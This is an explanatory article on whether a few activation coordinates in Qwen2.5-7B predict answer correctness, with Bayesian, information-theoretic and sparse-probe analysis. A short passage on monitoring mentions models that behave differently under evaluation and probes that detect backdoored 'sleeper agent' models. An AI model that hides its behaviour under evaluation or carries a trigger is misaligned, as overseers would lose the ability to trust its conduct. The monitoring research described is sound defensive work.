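# Sparse encoding of reward-relevant information in neural network activations

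## The question and the terms it needs

Sparse encoding of reward-relevant information is the hypothesis that a few of the numbers inside a neural network are enough to predict whether the network's output will receive a reward. For example, when Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight language model from Alibaba, has read a mathematics problem but not yet started its answer, each layer holds a list of 3,584 numbers. Someone could try to predict from all of them whether the answer will be right. The question is whether 36 of them (1%) would predict this about as well.

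Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) put the question in this form in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*. Earlier researchers had mostly fitted their predictors to the whole list of numbers at a layer, but Xu and colleagues reported that less than 1% of those numbers are enough. They motivated the search with an argument from Bayes' rule that everything relevant to a right-or-wrong outcome can in principle fit into one number.

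### What a layer holds

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a vector of numbers for every token at every layer. This vector is called an activation, or hidden state, and is usually written $h$. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, so a problem 200 tokens long gives 5,600 activations, or about 20 million numbers, before the answer begins. Xu and colleagues predict success from one activation at a time, taken at the end of the prompt in a layer they choose.

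Most current language models are transformers, and in a transformer the activations of successive layers form a running total. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, write the update at layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

The attention module brings in information from other tokens. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block then starts from $h'_\ell$, the total after attention's addition, and transforms each token's vector separately. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself and that every layer reads from and adds to.

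A coordinate is one entry in this vector, say entry 1,517 at layer 5. Xu and colleagues call it a "neuron", though many researchers use that word only for a hidden unit inside the MLP block. *Reviser* (2026), a paper on text editing, gives the configuration of Qwen2.5-7B. In that model, the MLP block expands the 3,584 coordinates into 18,944 hidden units, or MLP neurons, applies a nonlinear function, and compresses the result back into 3,584 numbers, which it adds to the stream. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) found that one MLP neuron in a small model responds to French text and, as far as they could tell, to little else.

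The nonlinear function acts on each MLP neuron separately, which makes each neuron a distinct unit, but nothing in the network's design singles out individual coordinates of the residual stream. As Elhage and colleagues point out, one could rotate all 3,584 coordinates together and adjust every weight matrix that reads from the stream or writes to it, without changing the network's behavior. The rotation would spread the information held in a special set of 36 coordinates across the others. Gurnee and colleagues therefore see no reason to expect sparsity in the residual stream, apart from quirks of optimization.

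Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, report that individual coordinates do have special significance in trained transformers. They tentatively attribute this to Adam, a common training algorithm that rescales its updates coordinate by coordinate. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) adds that researchers had described these unusual coordinates only as anomalies, without identifying a function for them. Whether 36 coordinates can predict success therefore depends on what training produces and can't be determined from the transformer's design alone.

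A direction combines any number of coordinates into a single number, the weighted sum $w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + \dots$. Suppose that success depends on the gap between two coordinates, $h_1 - h_2$, and that the two coordinates rise and fall together by far more than the gap does. The gap then predicts success perfectly, while either coordinate alone predicts almost nothing. The same can happen with thousands of coordinates. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, a feature sometimes lies close to one neuron or one direction but often spreads over many coordinates. The argument from Bayes' rule therefore supports the claim that one number is enough, but not the claim that a few coordinates are enough.

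### Reward, value and the scoring of a forecast

A binary reward, $R$, is an outcome scored 1 or 0. For a mathematics problem, a grader compares the final answer with the reference solution and marks it right or wrong. The value of a state $s$ (the prompt plus whatever the model has written so far) is the probability that $R$ will be 1 if the model continues from there:

$$V(s) = P(R = 1 \mid s)$$

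If the model attempts the same problem 100 times with random sampling and gets it right 62 times, the value at the prompt is about 0.62. Value depends on both the problem and the model, since a stronger model would have a higher value at the same prompt.

Value also moves as the answer unfolds, and the temporal-difference error, or TD error, tracks the movement. It is the change in estimated value from one step to the next. If the estimate rises from 0.62 at the prompt to 0.9 after a useful substitution, the TD error of that step is +0.28. A sign slip that then drops the estimate to 0.2 has a TD error of −0.7. At the end the reward itself takes the place of the next estimate, so a right answer from a state valued at 0.9 gives +0.1. (Xu and colleagues also discount later values, but by a factor of 0.99999 per step, which hardly matters.)

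A probe is a small predictor that a researcher trains on the activations of a frozen network, whose own weights no longer change. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability. Xu and colleagues use a slightly larger probe with one hidden layer.

They score the probe's forecasts by AUC, the chance that a randomly drawn success gets a higher score than a randomly drawn failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose a probe gives scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 to three problems that the model solves, and 0.6 and 0.2 to two that it fails. Five of the six pairs of a success and a failure are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.83. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would leave it unchanged. A probe can therefore have a high AUC and still be badly wrong about the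 probabilities.

An AUC of 1 is usually unattainable because the outcome depends partly on chance in the sampling. If half the problems had a value of 0.8 and the other half 0.2, someone who knew every value exactly would reach an AUC of only 0.80 (counting ties as half).

### Three claims that need different evidence

If 36 coordinates predict success, a reader might conclude that the activation contains information about success, that a few coordinates are enough to read it, or that the network itself uses those coordinates. These are separate claims, and evidence for one may not be enough to establish the others.

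Taken strictly, the claim that the information is present is nearly trivial. The text of the problem determines the value for a given model, so any activations from which the text can be reconstructed also contain the value, even if recovering it means running the model a hundred times. Researchers want to know whether a simple predictor can extract it. They test this by training a probe on one set of problems and checking whether it beats chance on another set, and preferably also beats simple cues such as the length of the question.

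Even then, the probe may be computing the feature itself rather than reading it from the activation. Yonatan Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) quotes a warning that a complex probe may infer features the network does not use. Barez and colleagues recommend simple probes and a control that Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019, which involves training the same probe on random labels and measuring how much worse it does. If the gap is small, the score reflects the probe's capacity more than the activation's content. A failed probe is also weak evidence that the information is absent, since it may be there in a form the probe cannot read.

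To show that a few coordinates are enough, a researcher has to give the probe only those few. Gurnee and colleagues use what they call a k-sparse probe, a linear predictor with at most $k$ nonzero weights. The researcher must choose the coordinates using the training problems and score the probe on new ones, because there are roughly $10^{86}$ ways to pick 36 coordinates out of 3,584, and some will fit any small sample by coincidence. Nobody can try them all, so researchers rank the coordinates by some measure of importance and keep the highest-ranked ones, though this can miss a better set.

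Even if the chosen set of 36 coordinates works on fresh problems, 36 drawn at random may do as well. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes the residual stream as rich and redundant compared with the model's output, so many coordinates may repeat the information about success. Only a comparison with random sets of the same size can show whether that information is concentrated in a few coordinates or repeated across many.

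A probe alone cannot show whether the network uses the coordinates, because that is a causal question. Barez and colleagues note that an activation can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. To test for use, researchers interfere with the network while it runs. In an ablation, they set the chosen coordinates to zero or to their mean and measure how the answers change. In activation patching, they copy the coordinates' values from one run into another, for example from a problem the model nearly always solves into one it nearly always fails, and check whether the output shifts accordingly.

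Both tests are easy to overinterpret. If accuracy stays the same after an ablation, the network may still have been using the removed coordinates, with other parts supplying the same information once they were gone. If accuracy collapses, the network needed the coordinates, but possibly for information unrelated to reward. A probe can also succeed on 36 coordinates when the network relies on a direction that runs through all 3,584, if those 36 happen to track that direction closely enough.

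### What "sparse" means here

Sparse encoding here means that a few coordinates carry the information about reward and the rest add little. Gurnee and colleagues borrow a scale from neuroscience that runs from local coding, in which a single neuron responds to one specific stimulus, through sparse coding, in which a subset of neurons encodes a feature, to population coding, in which the responses of a whole brain region matter. The question is where information about reward falls on this scale.

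"Sparse" also often describes activity, meaning that only a few units are active on any one input. Researchers who train sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation as a few active features from a large dictionary, usually use the word this way. Sparse activity does not imply that a few units carry the information. If each problem activates a different 20 units in a layer of 10,000, activity is very sparse, but a predictor might need all 10,000 as inputs. Conversely, every coordinate in a residual stream could be nonzero on every problem while the same 36 contained all the information relevant to success.

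In reinforcement learning, "sparse reward" has another meaning: rewards arrive rarely. For example, a model may write 500 tokens of reasoning and receive a single 0 or 1 at the end. Xu and colleagues work with rewards of this kind, but "sparse" in their title describes the set of coordinates. How often rewards arrive affects how one trains a probe, but it does not determine how many coordinates the probe needs.

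### Why the answer matters

The most immediate use is monitoring. A forecast at the end of the prompt would let an operator use more computation on problems the model will probably get wrong, before it writes a long, useless answer. Xu and colleagues also suggest, but have not tested, that a mismatch between a model's internal value estimate and its outward behaviour might help identify a model that acts differently under evaluation.

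This kind of monitoring only needs the information to be readable. Barez and colleagues give the example of a linear probe that MacDiarmid and colleagues built in 2024 to detect "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger appears in the input. The probe reached an AUC above 0.99, although no one had shown that the network used the information the probe read.

Sparsity reduces the compute needed for monitoring only slightly, because a linear probe on all 3,584 coordinates needs just 3,584 multiplications, against roughly seven billion for the model to process a single token. It reduces storage more noticeably. At two bytes per number, a log of 36 coordinates takes 72 bytes per token per layer, while a log of the whole activation takes about 7,000.

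A few coordinates that predict success are useful for intervention only if the network also uses them as its running estimate of success. If it did, researchers could raise or lower that estimate, leave the other 99% of the activation alone, and watch what changed in the reasoning. Xu and colleagues name such steering as a next step, and they warn that the same access could let someone manipulate a model's behaviour in unintended ways.

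There is also the scientific question of whether information about reward is located in particular coordinates. If it is, researchers can look for the same coordinates on other tasks and in other models trained from the same base, and can study what else those coordinates do. If the information is spread through the whole stream, a list of 36 coordinates describes the probe more than the network, and the direction is better to study.

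## Why a single number suffices to predict a binary outcome

Xu and colleagues show in a few lines that if the 3,584 coordinates of an activation can be combined in any way, a single number is enough to predict whether the answer will be right.

### From Bayes' rule to the log-likelihood ratio

Before looking at the activation, the best forecast is the model's overall success rate, the prior $\pi = P(R=1)$. After looking, it is the posterior $P(R=1 \mid h)$. Bayes' rule connects them:

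$$P(R=1 \mid h) = \frac{\pi\, p(h \mid R=1)}{\pi\, p(h \mid R=1) + (1-\pi)\, p(h \mid R=0)}$$

Here $p(h \mid R=1)$ is how common the activation $h$ is among problems the model gets right, and $p(h \mid R=0)$ is how common it is among those it gets wrong. Dividing the top and bottom by the numerator leaves 1 over 1 plus a ratio. With the sigmoid function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, which turns any number into a probability, the same equation becomes

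$$P(R=1 \mid h) = \sigma\!\left(T(h) + \log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\right), \qquad T(h) = \log\frac{p(h \mid R=1)}{p(h \mid R=0)}$$

The second term inside the sigmoid, the prior log-odds, is the same for every activation, so $h$ affects the forecast only through the log-likelihood ratio $T(h)$.

For example, if a model solves 75% of its problems, its prior odds of success are 3 to 1. If an activation is six times as common among failures as among successes, its likelihood ratio is 1/6, so the odds fall to 3 × 1/6 = 1/2 and the posterior probability of success is 1/3. In logarithms, the prior contributes 1.10 and $T(h)$ contributes −1.79, and the sigmoid of their sum, −0.69, is 1/3. Any other activation with a likelihood ratio of 1/6 gives the same forecast, even if it differs in every coordinate.

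*The Design of Global Correlation Quantifiers and Continuous Notions of Statistical Sufficiency* (2019) points out that keeping the posterior would work as well as keeping $T(h)$, because the two differ only by the prior odds, which are constant. $T(h)$ is more practical when the success rate changes. If harder problems pushed the rate down to 50%, while successes and failures each kept their own distribution of activations, $T(h)$ would stay the same and only the prior term would need updating. The activation in the example would then give a forecast of 1/7, but the order of the forecasts and the AUC would not change.

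The posterior is also the average of the value $V(s)$ over all the states that produce the activation $h$. If two states with values of 0.9 and 0.5 produced the same activation equally often, the posterior would be 0.7. If each activation comes from only one state, the posterior equals that state's value.

Statisticians call a summary like $T(h)$ a sufficient statistic, meaning that it keeps everything the data say about the target. Lynch, Vitale and colleagues (2015), in *An information-theoretic approach to the gravitational-wave burst detection problem*, give a short proof that the likelihood ratio is sufficient for any choice between two hypotheses. In the notation used here, it starts from

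$$p(h \mid R=1) = e^{T(h)}\, p(h \mid R=0)$$

Activations with the same value of $T$ are all more common under success than under failure by the same factor, so once $T$ is known, learning which activation occurred does not improve the forecast.

The whole activation is also a sufficient statistic, but it includes information the forecast doesn't need. *Information Bottleneck and its Applications in Deep Learning* (2019) defines a minimal sufficient statistic as one that can be computed from every other sufficient statistic. $T(h)$ meets this definition because any summary that preserves the forecast determines the posterior, which determines $T(h)$.

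### At most one bit

Information theory gives a second way to see how little a forecaster needs. The entropy of $R$ measures how uncertain the outcome is before anyone looks at the activation. With a success rate of $p$, it is

$$H(R) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The entropy of a binary outcome is largest when the probability of success, $p$, is 0.5, where it equals 1 bit. Xu and colleagues used a version of Qwen2.5-7B further trained with reinforcement learning. It solved 75.2% of MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and 93.0% of GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, so the entropy of the outcome is about 0.81 bits on MATH500 and 0.37 bits on GSM8K.

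Mutual information is the part of this uncertainty that the activation removes. *Mutual Information as a Tool for Optimal Classification* (2026) writes it as the entropy before observation minus the entropy that remains afterwards:

$$I(R;h) = H(R) - H(R \mid h)$$

The remaining entropy cannot be negative, so $I(R;h)$ is at most $H(R)$, which is at most 1 bit, however large $h$ is. At 16 bits per coordinate, an activation of Qwen2.5-7B takes up 57,344 bits, but it can contain at most 1 bit of information about whether the answer is right.

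The bound also makes the claim that one number suffices more meaningful. All 57,344 bits could be combined into a single enormous number without loss, but the posterior, unlike that number, can be rounded with little loss. For forecasts near one half, rounding to the nearest percentage point loses less than a ten-thousandth of a bit.

Compressing an activation can never add information about the outcome. This is the data-processing inequality. For any function $f$,

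$$I(R; f(h)) \le I(R; h)$$

Lynch and colleagues note that the two sides are equal exactly when $f(h)$ is a sufficient statistic, so $T(h)$ loses no information about the outcome. Any other summary, including a set of 36 coordinates, loses some information unless $T(h)$ can be computed from it.

By the same inequality, the activation $h$ cannot contain more information about success than the text so far, because the network computes $h$ from that text. In the earlier example, where half the problems have a value of 0.8 and half have a value of 0.2, knowing each problem's value exactly provides only 0.28 bits. The information at the last token of the prompt need not shrink from layer to layer, however, because attention keeps bringing in information from other tokens.

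### From bits to errors

A bit count is hard to interpret until it is converted into an error rate, and Fano's inequality does this. Suppose a forecaster uses $h$ to guess whether the answer will be right, and guesses wrongly with probability $P_e$. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, explain the idea as follows. To find out the truth from the guess, first ask whether the guess was correct. With only two possible outcomes, the answer settles the matter, so the uncertainty left over cannot exceed the uncertainty about whether the guess was correct:

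$$H(R \mid h) \le H_2(P_e)$$

where $H_2$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability $P_e$. A forecaster who has little information must therefore make many errors.

On MATH500, someone who always predicts success is wrong 24.8% of the time. To bring their error rate down to 10%, they need $H(R \mid h)$ to be at most $H_2(0.1)$, or 0.47 bits. The activation would have to supply at least 0.34 of the outcome's 0.81 bits of entropy.

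Fano's inequality gives only a lower bound on the error. *A New Approach of Deriving Bounds between Entropy and Error* (2013) pairs it with an upper bound by Kovalevskij, which for two outcomes is half the remaining entropy in bits. If the outcomes are balanced and the activation supplies 0.22 bits, then 0.78 bits remain, and the lowest achievable error rate is between 23% and 39%. The exact value depends on how the activations are distributed.

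### The Gaussian case

$T(h)$ has a simple form if the activations of successes and failures follow two bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions with different means, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$, and the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how the coordinates vary together. Each log-likelihood contains a term that is quadratic in $h$. Because the covariances are equal, these terms cancel in the ratio, and Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026), in *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC*, derive

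$$T(h) = (\mu_1 - \mu_0)^\top \Sigma^{-1}\left(h - \frac{\mu_0+\mu_1}{2}\right)$$

The single number is a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates plus a constant. It gives the activation's position along one direction, and a linear probe can recover it exactly.

How well it predicts depends on the separation $d'$, the distance between the two means measured in units of the spread:

$$d' = \sqrt{(\mu_1-\mu_0)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1-\mu_0)}$$

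Among successes, $T(h)$ has a mean of $d'^2/2$, and among failures $-d'^2/2$, with a variance of $d'^2$ in both groups. Now draw one success and one failure at random. The difference between their scores has a mean of $d'^2$ and a variance of $2d'^2$, and AUC is the probability that this difference is positive:

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi(x)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. Ushio and colleagues also show that no score can do better than this and that the lowest error rate, averaged over successes and failures, is $\Phi(-d'/2)$. The table applies these formulas to balanced outcomes.

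| AUC | Separation $d'$ | Information about $R$ (bits) | Fano's lower bound on error | Lowest error in the Gaussian case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.09 | 32% | 36% |
| 0.80 | 1.19 | 0.22 | 23% | 28% |
| 0.90 | 1.81 | 0.42 | 14% | 18% |

Here, an AUC of 0.80 corresponds to less than a quarter of a bit, and even the best forecaster is wrong on more than a quarter of problems. AUC alone does not determine the amount of information. The mixture of problems with values of 0.8 and 0.2 also has an AUC of 0.80, but it provides 0.28 bits and allows an error rate of 20%.

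Real activations need not follow two Gaussians with equal covariances. When the covariances differ, the quadratic terms no longer cancel. Das and Geisler (2020), in *Methods to integrate multinormals and compute classification measures*, describe the best boundary between two Gaussian classes as quadratic in general and flat when the covariances are equal. Suppose that one coordinate has a mean of zero in both groups, but a standard deviation of 1 among successes and 2 among failures. The log-likelihood ratio is then

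$$T(h) = \log 2 - \tfrac{3}{8}h^2$$

This coordinate is still a single number, and it predicts success better than chance. But a linear probe on it would have an AUC of exactly 0.5, because large positive and large negative values both indicate failure. A probe with a hidden layer, like the one Xu and colleagues use, can learn this nonlinear relationship.

### The argument applies to any binary question

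The derivation assumes only that both outcomes occur and that the activations $h$ have some distribution under each. The network does not have to be good at mathematics. The same steps work for a network with random weights, or with the raw text of the problem in place of $h$.

The derivation also assumes nothing about $R$ except that it takes two values. A single log-likelihood ratio would still be sufficient if $R$ recorded whether the prompt is in French, or whether it has an even number of words. So the derivation is not evidence that networks treat reward differently from any other yes-or-no property. Each property has its own ratio, and $T(h)$ for correctness may be useless for predicting whether an answer is safe. With more than two outcomes, one ratio is generally not enough. Lynch and colleagues show that comparing each remaining hypothesis with a reference hypothesis is sufficient,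 so a grader who awards 0, 1, 2 or 3 points would require up to three ratios.

Sufficiency doesn't guarantee that the activation contains any information about success. If the two were independent, $T(h)$ would be zero for every $h$ and still be a sufficient statistic. Experiments are needed to test whether the information is present.

In practice, nobody knows the true likelihoods, and Lynch and colleagues stress that the compression is lossless only with the true ones. They detect short bursts of gravitational waves using a program that reduces the data streams from several detectors to a few scores and then combines these into one likelihood ratio. Each score relies on a simplified model of the signal or the noise, so some information is lost. In their tests, combining two scores generally detected fainter signals than using either one alone. With activations, estimating the distribution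 of 3,584 coordinates directly would be even harder, so researchers instead train a probe to estimate the posterior, and its output only approximates the ideal single number.

Xu and colleagues describe their reasoning as "motivation, not as rigorous proof". The derivation up to $T(h)$ is sound, but it does not justify their step from one number to a few coordinates.

### Why TD errors are different

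A binary outcome needs only one number because one probability fixes its whole distribution. A TD error can fall anywhere between −1 and 1, so describing its distribution may take many numbers, even though each TD error is a single number. Xu and colleagues extend the argument to TD errors on the grounds that the TD error is also a scalar, but that is not enough to justify the extension.

The way they measure TD errors is an example. They estimate the value at each paragraph boundary by having the model complete the answer several times and counting successes. Suppose the value is 0.5 before and after one paragraph, and 1 before and after another. Ignoring the tiny discount, the true TD error is zero in both cases. But with ten completions from each boundary, the estimated TD error would vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.22 in the first case, while in the second it would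 always be zero. The expected TD error alone would not distinguish these cases. Recording the values before and after the paragraph would, so the information is still low-dimensional, but it takes two numbers.

For a binary outcome, $T(h)$ and the prior are enough for any scoring rule. For the TD error $\delta$, the best single number can depend on how the prediction is scored. Xu and colleagues train their probe to minimise squared error, for which the best prediction is the conditional mean, $E[\delta \mid h]$. They then evaluate it by rank correlation, for which the best score can be different because it depends on the expected rank of $\delta$ rather than its expected value.

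The dataset also brings the task closer to the binary case, because it includes only paragraphs whose TD error is above 0.3 or below −0.3. Much of what the probe has to learn is therefore whether a paragraph helped or hurt, and the original argument holds unchanged for that yes-or-no question. Predicting how much the paragraph helped or hurt may need more than one number.

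## When that number can be read from a few coordinates

The log-likelihood ratio $T(h)$ is one number, but computing it may require all 3,584 coordinates of the activation. Xu and colleagues address this in one sentence, saying that since $T(h)$ is a scalar, "a small number of hidden neurons can be sufficient, in principle". They are right that this is possible, because a network could encode $T(h)$ in a single coordinate and use the rest for other things. But the derivation also holds for activations in which no small set of coordinates predicts anything.

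### Parity and rotation

Suppose every coordinate is 0 or 1, each a fair coin toss independent of the others, and $R$ is 1 exactly when the number of ones is odd. $R$ is then the parity, or exclusive-or, of the coordinates. Anyone who sees all 3,584 can work out $R$ for certain, so the activation supplies the full 1 bit, and the parity is a single number that suffices. Hide one coordinate, though, and the forecast goes back to 50%. Whatever the other 3,583 show, the hidden one is as likely to make the count odd as even. For every set $S$ that leaves out at least one coordinate,

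$$I(R;h) = 1 \text{ bit}, \qquad I(R;h_S) = 0$$

where $h_S$ is the part of the activation that lies in $S$. A linear probe gets nowhere even with all 3,584. Flipping every coordinate reverses the order of its scores but leaves the parity as it was (3,584 is even), so its AUC is exactly 0.5.

Nobody suggests that language models store success as a parity, but the Bayesian derivation applies to it without any change.

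Rotation gives a less artificial example. *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection* (Guyon and Elisseeff, 2003) describes a case with two coordinates, each with independent noise of standard deviation 1. One class is centered at (−1, −1) and the other at (1, 1), so each coordinate separates the classes by two standard deviations (an AUC of 0.92). After the axes are rotated by 45 degrees, one coordinate separates the classes by $2\sqrt2$ standard deviations (an AUC of 0.98) and the other does not separate them at all. The rotation preserves the information about the class, but puts all of it in a single coordinate.

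The same thing happens in 3,584 dimensions. A rotation multiplies $h$ by a matrix $Q$ that anyone can invert, so the data-processing inequality applies in both directions and

$$I(R; Qh) = I(R; h)$$

In a simple example, an activation has 3584 coordinates, each with independent noise of variance 1. Only the first coordinate differs on average between successes and failures, by 1.19, so it has an AUC of 0.80 by itself. Rotating the activation so that the informative direction runs equally through all the axes leaves each new coordinate with $1/\sqrt{3584}$, or about a sixtieth, of the original separation. The noise is still independent with variance 1, so a single coordinate now has an AUC of 0.506, while a linear probe on all of them still reaches 0.80.

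Mutual information, $T(h)$ and the best achievable AUC are therefore blind to the difference between a one-coordinate code and one spread over thousands.

### Three codes with the same total

How much information a few coordinates contain depends on how the activation encodes it. For example, an activation might have $d = 3{,}584$ coordinates and Gaussian noise with the same covariance among successes and failures. Using all the coordinates gives an AUC of 0.80, which corresponds to a separation $d'$ of 1.19. We then keep only $k = 36$ coordinates and fit the best predictor to them.

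In a concentrated code, 36 particular coordinates hold all the reward-relevant information. Squared separations add when noise is independent, so if the 36 contribute equally, each has a separation of $1.19/\sqrt{36} = 0.20$. Together they give an AUC of 0.80. A random draw of 36 coordinates contains on average only 0.36 of the informative ones. About 69% of draws contain none and have an AUC of exactly 0.50, draws with one reach 0.56, and the average over all draws is 0.52.

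In a spread code, all 3,584 coordinates hold equal shares with independent noise. Any 36 of them then have

$$d'_{36} = 1.19\sqrt{\frac{36}{3584}} = 0.12, \qquad \mathrm{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{0.12}{\sqrt2}\right) \approx 0.53$$

No method of choosing can improve on this, because the coordinates are interchangeable.

In a redundant code, every coordinate repeats the same noisy signal and adds private noise of its own:

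$$h_i = s + e_i$$

The shared signal $s$ has means 1.19 apart for success and failure and a variance of 1 within each group. The private noise $e_i$ has a variance of 4. The best use of $k$ such coordinates is their average. Averaging shrinks the private noise to $4/k$ but leaves the shared noise untouched, so

$$d'_k = \frac{1.19}{\sqrt{1 + 4/k}}$$

One coordinate has a separation of 0.53 and an AUC of 0.65. Any 36 coordinates together have a separation of 1.13 and an AUC of 0.79, and all 3,584 together have an AUC of 0.80.

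| Code | One informative coordinate | Best 36 | Random 36 (average) | All except the best 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Spread | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Redundant | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

These are pure cases, and real activations may mix them. If 36 coordinates held half of the squared separation and the others shared the rest equally, those 36 would give 0.72 and a random 36 would give about 0.53.

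### What a flat curve leaves open

Researchers look for a sparse code by withholding more and more coordinates from a trained probe and plotting its AUC against the pruning ratio, the share of coordinates withheld. Xu and colleagues use 15 pruning ratios from 0 to 0.99, starting with the coordinates they rank lowest. They treat a stable curve as "strong evidence for the existence of value neurons", their name for the few coordinates that remain.

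A flat curve rules out the spread code but not the redundant code. The spread code's AUC would fall to 0.72 with half the coordinates withheld, 0.60 with 90% withheld and 0.53 with 99% withheld. With the redundant code, the AUC stays within about 0.01 of its full value as long as 36 coordinates remain, whichever ones the researcher withholds, and even if the ranking is reversed. Nobody would notice such a small drop in practice, because an AUC of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.045 on a test set of 100 problems, 75 of them solved.

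Testing random sets of 36 coordinates can distinguish the two codes. Such sets would average 0.52 in the concentrated code and 0.79 in the redundant one, where the list of chosen coordinates is close to arbitrary. The gap of 0.27 is roughly six standard errors in the 100-problem example, so a small test set is enough to detect it. Xu and colleagues compare with random coordinates in their ablations and when they measure overlap between sets, but not for this curve.

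The chosen set is still necessary for the comparison because random sets alone would hardly distinguish the concentrated code (0.52) from the spread code (0.53). In both codes, a random 1% of the coordinates contains on average 1% of the squared separation.

In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) tested random subsets of a layer in image models and found that many nearly matched the full layer. They distinguished between whether some part of the layer can replace the whole and whether almost any part can. To test the second, they drew several random subsets of each size and looked at how much the results varied. Little variation suggests that the redundancy is spread through the whole layer rather than concentrated in particular places.

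The average score across random sets can hide a signal held by very few coordinates. If a single coordinate held everything, 99% of random sets of 36 would score 0.50 and 1% would score 0.80, for an average of 0.503. Large sets can also hide how few coordinates hold the signal. If only a tenth of the coordinates held it, each with an identical copy, 98% of random sets of 36 would include a copy and look as good as the full activation. Only 41% of random sets of five would include one.

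Nanda and colleagues also score redundancy as the share of coordinates that one can discard at random while keeping, on average, a given fraction of full performance. For 90% of the full AUC, the target would be 0.72. The redundant code reaches this with four coordinates and scores 0.999. The spread code needs 1,719 of its 3,584 coordinates and scores 0.52, even though none of its coordinates repeats another. The spread code's score is so high because AUC starts at 0.5 rather than 0 and rises more slowly as the separation grows. A researcher who used this score on reward probes would have to compare it with 0.52 rather than zero.

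Another control is to remove the chosen 36 coordinates and train a new probe on the other 3,548. This probe would perform at chance if the code were concentrated and would lose no measurable accuracy if it were redundant. The test is stricter than a comparison with random subsets. If a few coordinates carried the information unusually well and the rest carried it more weakly, the chosen set would beat random subsets, but the remaining coordinates would still predict success.

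### Correlated noise

The redundant code gains so little from its later coordinates because their noise is correlated. Neuroscientists have studied the same problem when asking how much each additional neuron adds to a population's information about a stimulus. They define noise as the variation in a neuron's response across repeats of the same stimulus, which corresponds here to the variation in a coordinate's activation across problems with the same outcome.

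Kafashan, Jaffe and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations*, explain that independent noise averages out, so information grows in proportion to the number of neurons. Shared noise can slow this growth or speed it up. Take two coordinates with noise of variance 1 and correlation $\rho$, each with a separation of 1. If success raises both, then

$$d'^2 = \frac{2}{1+\rho}$$

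and if it raises one and lowers the other, the denominator becomes $1-\rho$. With independent noise the pair has an AUC of 0.84. A correlation of 0.5 lowers this to 0.79 when the two move together and raises it to 0.92 when they move apart, because subtracting one from the other then cancels the noise and adds up the signal.

High correlation between coordinates is therefore not enough to make them redundant. Moreno-Bote and colleagues, in *Information-limiting correlations* (2014), found that removing correlations need not increase information. In their analysis, only one kind of correlation, which they call differential correlation, puts a ceiling on information. It comes from noise that shifts each neuron's response in proportion to how much its average response changes with the stimulus. No decoder can average this noise away, because it looks exactly like a change in the stimulus.

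Moosavi, Hindupur and Shimazaki (2026), in *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise*, restate the result in two formulas. If $f'$ lists the changes in the neurons' average responses, and $I_0$ is the information the population would have without the shared noise, then

$$\Sigma = \Sigma_0 + \epsilon f' f'^\top, \qquad I = \frac{I_0}{1+\epsilon I_0}$$

so $I$ can never exceed $1/\epsilon$, however many neurons there are. The redundant code is an instance of this. Put $d'^2$ in place of $I$, and let $f'$ list the mean differences, which are 1.19 for every coordinate. The shared variance of 1 then makes $\epsilon = 1/1.19^2$, the private noise alone gives $I_0 = 1.19^2k/4$, and the second formula becomes

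$$d'^2_k = 1.19^2\,\frac{k}{k+4}$$

which is the square of the earlier expression for $d'_k$.

The 4 in the denominator is the ratio of private to shared variance, which is also the number of coordinates needed to reach half of the maximum squared separation. A larger ratio makes the redundancy harder to see. With a private variance of 400, the correlation between any two coordinates would be only 0.0025, but the maximum separation would not change. All 3,584 coordinates together would reach an AUC of 0.79, while a random 36 would reach only 0.60. Moreno-Bote and colleagues warn that differential correlations are likely to be very small and hidden by other, harmless correlations.

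Moosavi and colleagues also give an exact formula for what one more neuron adds. Translated to activations, it says to predict the new coordinate linearly from those already chosen, and then to compare how far success shifts it with how far the prediction shifts:

$$\text{gain in } d'^2 = \frac{(\text{actual shift} - \text{predicted shift})^2}{\text{variance left unpredicted}}$$

In the redundant code, the first 36 coordinates predict that the 37th will shift by 1.07, and it actually shifts by 1.19. They leave a variance of 4.1 in the 37th coordinate unpredicted. The gain from adding it is 0.0035, compared with 0.28 for the first coordinate. A coordinate is completely redundant when its shift equals the prediction.

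The formula also implies, less obviously, that a coordinate can be very useful even if it does not predict success by itself. Suppose coordinate A has a separation of 1, coordinate B has a separation of 0, and their noise has a correlation of 0.9. B's predicted shift is 0.9 and its actual shift is 0, so the gain is $0.81/0.19 = 4.3$. A alone has an AUC of 0.76, B alone 0.50, and the two together 0.95. A linear probe can use B to estimate A's noise and subtract it.

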